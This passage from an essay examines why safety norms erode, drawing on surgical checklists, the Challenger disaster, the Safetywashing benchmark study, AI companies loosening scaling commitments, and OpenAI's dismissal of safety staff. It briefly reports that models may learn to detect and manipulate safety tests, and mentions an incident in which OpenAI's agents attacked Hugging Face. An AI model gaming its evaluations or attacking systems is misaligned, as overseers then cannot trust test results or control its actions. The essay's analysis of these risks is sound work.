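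Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist too, and reported using it in nearly every operation. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by David Urbach and colleagues, compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with three months afterwards, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a rise of 3%, so an effect as large as the 47% fall in deaths at the eight hospitals is very unlikely. Among children in Ontario, the complication rate barely changed, from 4.08% to 4.12%.

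In the subtitle of *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) ask whether the checklist was "Overpromised or Underdelivered". Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought hospitals had underdelivered. In an editorial on the Ontario results, reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, he doubted that staff had used the list as often as hospitals reported. A nurse can tick all 19 boxes alone while the surgeon is washing, and managers will see only the completed form. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, a study in which researchers watched operations, found that compliance fell short and differed between surgical specialties.

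Poor use is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because use was far from perfect in the eight hospitals too. Teams there completed all six tracked safety steps in 34% of operations before the checklist and 57% afterwards. That improvement seems small for a 47% fall in deaths.

The research designs were also weak. The eight hospitals had no comparison group, their staff knew that researchers were watching, and the number of deaths was small, falling from roughly 56 to 32. All 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* used whichever patients were convenient. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which wound infections fell from 24.1% to 11.5% after bowel surgery but rose from 7.4% to 13.9% after heart surgery. The rise may have been chance, but a hospital that reported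 only the bowel surgery figures would have made the checklist look like a clear success. Ontario's study was also a before-and-after comparison, and people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to its methods.

In the best-designed test, Arvid Haugen and colleagues had surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals adopt the checklist in random order. They reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

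Death rates alone can't show whether a checklist is weak or neglected. If the checklist cuts deaths by 47% when a team really uses it, Ontario's 8.5% fall would mean that only about 18% of teams did. But if it cuts deaths by only 8.5%, the same fall could have happened with every team using it faithfully. The evidence probably best fits a moderate benefit, smaller than the first study suggested and reduced further by half-hearted use.

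Whatever the benefit, Ontario's reports of near-perfect use were poor evidence of a norm. Trial registers were similarly weak evidence when teams entered a vague phrase in the outcome field. A reported rate close to 100% is a good reason to send an observer, because the early sign of symbolic compliance is a gap between what people report and what an observer sees.

### How engineers got used to damaged seals

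The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage them.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers came to abandon that assumption. They found a damaged ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, calculated that a ring would still seal with considerably more damage, and judged the risk acceptable. After a cold-weather launch in January 1985, they found that gas had got past the first ring in a joint, and later that year they found a first ring that had burned through. Each time, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, analysed the problem, accepted a wider range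 of damage and kept flying.

Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts what it would once have regarded as a breach of its own standards. On her account, the engineers followed NASA's review procedures throughout, so it took no recklessness or rule-breaking. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers found the argument weak, partly because the same people had called the joint an acceptable risk for years. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

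Critics think Vaughan blames the managers too little. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that power explains the decision better than culture does, because managers who wanted to launch overrode the engineers who objected. During the final discussion, a Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his superiors in writing six months earlier that the joint could lead to deaths, so he at least had not come to see the damage as normal.

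The criticism is persuasive about that last night. Vaughan's account better explains the previous four years, when engineers themselves kept approving flights. It also gained support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up after insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The official report on Columbia agreed with Vaughan, but she helped write it, so it is not independent support for her account.

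A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. Even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the first 24 had a 38% chance of all going well (0.96²⁴).

The warning sign is that people move a limit after reaching it, without new evidence that going further is safe. Some changes to Anthropic's safety policy deserve scrutiny for this reason. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude the threat from any sophisticated insider. On 10 February 2026 it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model could do the work of a junior researcher. Two weeks later it dropped that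 threshold and kept only a higher one.

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed tests, and it published every change, so outsiders can follow any drift. None of this shows that it accepted a danger. Biologists also relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA, but they did so after learning that the risk was smaller than they had feared, whereas a company learns nothing about risk from being three days late.

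### What if nobody can measure safety?

A norm is harder to establish when colleagues cannot tell who is complying. Anybody can see whether an anaesthetist is in the room, but two AI developers can both say their models have become safer and mean different things.

*Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether popular AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) measure anything apart from general ability. For each of dozens of language models, the researchers combined results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of the results that captures the most variation between models. The researchers then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

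Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' capabilities. The correlation was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. At 0.8, differences in capability account for about 64% of the variation in the rankings (0.8²). Many safety scores also rose with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model, do no safety work and report progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. Other benchmarks, including one for social bias and one for unethical conduct in text adventure games, showed a weak or negative relationship with capability.

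If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general capability, it is a poor way to tell a careful developer from one that merely has more computers. The benchmark can still be useful, since a model that knows more may mislead people less.

Since 2024 the difficulty has spread from research benchmarks to the tests that companies use to decide on safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model is low, but passing the tests does not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate them.

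Anthropic responded by relying less on fixed levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that every developer in the industry make a "strong argument" that its model will not cause a catastrophe. This leaves room for better tests, but Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It is hard to rebuke a colleague for missing a standard that each developer interprets for itself. There has been some progress on narrower questions. For example, OpenAI has measures of how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning, separate from whether the model gets the right answer.

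If a safety test ranks models in nearly the same order as a general test, it probably can't support a norm. Anyone can check for this early sign by ranking models on both tests.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition can undo a commitment a company has already made. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened published safety commitments in 2025 and 2026, and both referred to what their rivals might do.

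OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if it rated the remaining risk as medium or lower after adding safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It presented this as a response to shifts at the frontier, and said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and that OpenAI had also made its tests for disinformation optional.

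Anthropic made a larger change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) said that if a model in training became too capable for the existing security, "we will pause training" until the company met the stricter standard. Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the language about pausing and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, explaining that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

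The old promise was less firm than it sounded because it had an exception, which grew over time, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it might do so if any developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and by 2026 the exception had become the main principle.

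Anthropic mainly argues that a careful company that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research. It also blames unclear thresholds and a political climate that favours growth over safety, and points out that no company can yet meet the highest security standard without help from governments. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

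In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that critics reply that Anthropic broke its word. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would much disturb its business plans. They ask why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, were hostile to Anthropic's policy change at first but ended up mildly in favour. They worry that other companies will use it as an excuse, and think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and would rather it were honest. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so triggered expensive safeguards. The company kept its existing protections, began publishing regular reports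 on overall risk, and promised to try to match any rival's better safeguards if the cost was similar.

In Bicchieri's terms, Anthropic replaced a promise to act regardless of what others did with a preference to conform if others do. People follow established norms this way, but it is a poor way to start one. If every developer waits for the rest, none has a threshold of zero, which someone must have for a norm to start in Granovetter's model. OpenAI's clause worsens the problem because a single careless rival could trigger it. If each of three rivals has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards this year, the chance that at least one will is about 27% (1 − 0.9³).

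On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came as criticism from AI safety advocates was growing, and that the company's shares rose.

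Investors evidently did not regard a short delay as ruinous, though six weeks is a mild test of the claim that no company can afford to stop alone. The delay also shows that a company can pause without having promised to. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to predict what Anthropic will do next time, and since April Anthropic's policy has only permitted a pause. The sign to watch for is an exception for competitors' behaviour that widens with each revision. Such exceptions tempt companies partly because antitrust law makes it risky for them to promise one another to slow down.

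### When the people who know can't speak freely

Many lapses in AI safety are visible only to a developer's own staff, so a norm may depend on their willingness to object. Suppose ten employees know that their company skipped a test, and each independently has a 20% chance of telling an outside evaluator. The evaluator then has an 89% chance of hearing from at least one of them. If fear cuts each person's chance of telling to 5%, the evaluator's chance of hearing falls to 40%.

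Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were the first two names on the joint paper on written reasoning, and both had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

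ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

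Korbak, Balesni and Wang give different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak says the company told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put the reason in writing. He says that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, in a letter they published on 8 October, the three also denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press.

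Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its specific reasons and METR declined to comment. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but the effect of a dismissal on colleagues depends on what they believe happened. The letter describes current staff as "afraid to speak" and says such abrupt dismissals are chilling an open culture. This account comes from three people with a grievance, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested it. It is still plausible, because employees saw two colleagues who had worked with outside investigators lose their jobs and heard only rumours about why.

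The letter also expresses fear that OpenAI will end its work with METR or give auditors much narrower access. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators and agrees with the letter's recommendations, so a reduction in their access, which outsiders could check, would be an early sign of trouble.

Companies had already tried some remedies. When AI workers called for better whistleblower protection in 2024, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Anthropic has a policy against retaliation and promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it may not cover conversations with a private evaluator. OpenAI has also published the confidentiality terms it sets for outside testers. Clear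 terms help most if employees know in advance what they may tell those testers.

### Early signs and attempted remedies

Free-riding and weak links between research communities can also keep a criterion from becoming practice.

| Condition | How it undermines the practice | Early sign | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic compliance | People satisfy the checker by completing a form | Reported use is near 100% but observers see much less | Watching operations in Colorado, which exposed the gap |
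| Gradual acceptance of deviation | Each harmless breach makes the next look safe | People move a limit after reaching it, without new evidence | NASA redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office after Challenger, but lost Columbia in 2003 |
| No agreed measure | Nobody can show that a colleague fell short | A safety test ranks models in the same order as a general test | Long laboratory trials, which newer models overtook |
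| Competition | Careful companies fear losing to careless ones | Exceptions for rivals' behaviour get wider | Promises to match rivals' better safeguards, and laws that hold companies to their own policies |
| Employer control of information | Staff who see a lapse are afraid to report it | Staff stop objecting, or evaluators lose access | Hotlines, policies against retaliation and legal protection for some reports |
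| Free-riding on a shared reputation | Members enjoy the programme's good name and leave the work to others | Members improve no faster than non-members | Outside certification in the chemical industry |
| Weak links between communities | The people who devise a test have little influence on those who would run it | Few people write papers or change jobs across the divide | Shared research agendas such as the Singapore Consensus, with no decision yet traced to them |
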